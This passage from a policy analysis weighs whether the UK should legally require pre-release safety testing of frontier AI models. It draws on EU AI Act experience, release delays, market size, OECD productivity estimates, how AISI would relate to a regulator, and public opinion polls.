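Reynolds also said that this was "not something any one country could pass a law for" (Faisal, 2026, *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*). If so, Britain has a strong reason to seek rules jointly with other countries. Yet in September the UK had not signed a Finnish-led declaration calling for AI to stay under human control and for compulsory measures before release (Wingate, 2026, *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*). Burnham plans to pursue a global code through Britain's G20 presidency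 in 2027. Parliament could meanwhile pass a testing law that takes effect only once certain other countries have adopted similar rules. Britain would then avoid acting alone, but its law would be delayed until the slowest of those countries had acted.

### Evidence from the European Union

The EU has already taken the kind of legal step that Reynolds warned about. Its AI Act has imposed duties on developers of new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Developers of models that may pose "systemic risk" must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations fall into this category. The European Commission can examine a model and, if necessary, restrict it or order its withdrawal.

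OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after those duties began, and made it available in Europe. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had also agreed to follow the Act's code of practice, which generally expects independent evaluators to test the riskiest models. These companies evidently thought the European market was worth the effort of complying.

Several well-known delays in Europe happened before these duties applied:

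- Google opened its Bard chatbot to about 180 countries in May 2023, but the EU had to wait until July after an Irish regulator raised privacy concerns.
- Anthropic opened its Claude website to the British public in July 2023 and to EU users in May 2024.
- Meta said in July 2024 that it would withhold a model that could handle images from the EU because of an unpredictable regulatory environment.
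- OpenAI launched its video generator Sora in December 2024 without Britain or the EU, and both got it about twelve weeks later.

Privacy law explains the Bard delay better than AI law does, and Britain has very similar privacy law. Britain waited as long as the EU for Sora despite having no AI law, which counts against Reynolds's argument. Meta's decision is better evidence for it, since the company directly blamed regulation.

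The Centre for the Governance of AI found that 11% of releases were delayed or withheld in the EU and 7% in the UK, which also suggests that EU regulation has some downside. Even if regulation caused the whole difference, it would affect about one release in 25. But one important release could matter more than several minor ones. AISI had access to Claude Mythos Preview in April, while the EU was still negotiating for a Mythos model in late May.

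EU law also differs from what British campaigners want, because developers do much of the testing themselves and can release a model without waiting for a government's decision. The European record is good evidence that frontier developers will accept binding rules, but weaker evidence that they would accept a regulator with the power to delay a release.

### The size of the British market

Britain has about 69 million people, compared with 450 million in the EU, and its economy is roughly a fifth the size of the EU's. A developer that spends £5 million preparing for an official test can spread the cost over far more customers in the EU. British ministers therefore have less bargaining power than European ones.

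But testing need not cost developers much. AISI examined GPT-6.2 Astra in four days, and OpenAI cooperated without a legal duty. If a compulsory test delayed a British launch by two weeks, a developer that makes 3% of its sales in Britain would lose only about 0.1% of its annual revenue, even if it sold nothing there during that time. The actual loss would be smaller, because most customers would keep paying for the older model. OpenAI has described Britain as one of its top three markets for paying subscribers, so leaving would be expensive.

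A developer might worry more about a British test's effects abroad. Other countries might copy the test, each with different requirements, and customers elsewhere would hear about it if a British regulator banned a model as too dangerous. A company might therefore resist a British testing law more strongly than its British sales alone would justify.

The US government could also object on the developers' behalf. Its AI testing centre has instructions to resist burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, and it could link model access to trade or intelligence cooperation. This is a better reason for caution about a testing law than the fear that companies will abandon the British market. But avoiding such a law would not guarantee access, since Britain had none in June, when an American order cut it off from two Claude models.

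### What lost access would cost

The business committee quotes OECD estimates that AI could raise British productivity growth by 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year. At the top of that range, the economy would gain up to £38 billion in output each year and could be £400 billion larger after a decade. These estimates cover AI in general, so the gains do not all depend on getting the newest model on the day it is released.

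If Britain always got new models two months late, and every gain arrived two months late too, it would lose about £6 billion of output a year at the top of the OECD range. The true figure would probably be much lower, because companies often take longer than two months to start using a new model properly. Permanent exclusion would be far more damaging. Reynolds's economic argument therefore depends on how likely developers would be to stay away for good, and Europe's experience suggests that short delays are more likely.

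Developers let AISI test unfinished models with some safeguards switched off partly because the institute cannot punish them for what it finds. If its results could lead directly to a ban, a developer's lawyers might advise the company to share only what the law required. AISI could then lose this early access and get less help from developers in understanding their models, even though it would have a legal right to examine them.

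A separate regulator would reduce this problem. In British aviation, similarly, the Air Accidents Investigation Branch investigates crashes and the Civil Aviation Authority enforces safety rules. Pilots can speak more openly to investigators who will not take away their licences. But an accident investigation can take a year, while a frontier regulator might need AISI's results within days of a planned release. Developers would soon treat AISI as part of the regulator if it passed on every alarming result, but if it withheld results, the regulator might approve a model that AISI knew was dangerous.

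Parliament could give the regulator a legal right to run a fixed set of tests on every frontier model, and let AISI keep doing deeper research by agreement. Developers might still withdraw from the voluntary part in protest. If they did, AISI would lose some insight into unfinished models, but the UK would keep a minimum level of access that did not depend on a company's willingness to cooperate or its launch schedule.

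The government's October clause also weakens its case, because ministers evidently thought developers would tolerate some compulsion. They can argue that the clause is narrower than a requirement to test every frontier model before release, but then the disagreement is about how much to require, and Reynolds's warning about any legal step is too broad.

### What the public thinks

British polls show strong support for compulsory safety checks. In January 2025 YouGov surveyed 2,344 British adults for Control AI, a group that campaigns for stricter regulation. It found that 87% would back a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release. The wording probably raised that figure, because few people would oppose requiring proof of safety unless they were told that such proof may be impossible for a general-purpose model.

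A survey for the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, covered 3,513 UK residents in late 2024. It found that 88% thought it important that the government or regulators could stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm to the public. That is closer to the business committee's proposed power to pause or ban models, but it doesn't show whether people think every model should first pass a test.

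City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK’s broken AI policy* reports that three-quarters of the public support giving AISI statutory powers, and that only 9% trust technology executives to act in the national interest on safety. The business committee would instead give those powers to a separate body, but few poll respondents are likely to have considered the difference.

These questions don't test Reynolds's argument, because the pollsters didn't ask people to accept any drawbacks. Support might fall if pollsters told people that they would get new models a month after Americans, or that some developers might leave. But it might stay high, since someone who uses a chatbot to write emails may not mind waiting a month for a better one.
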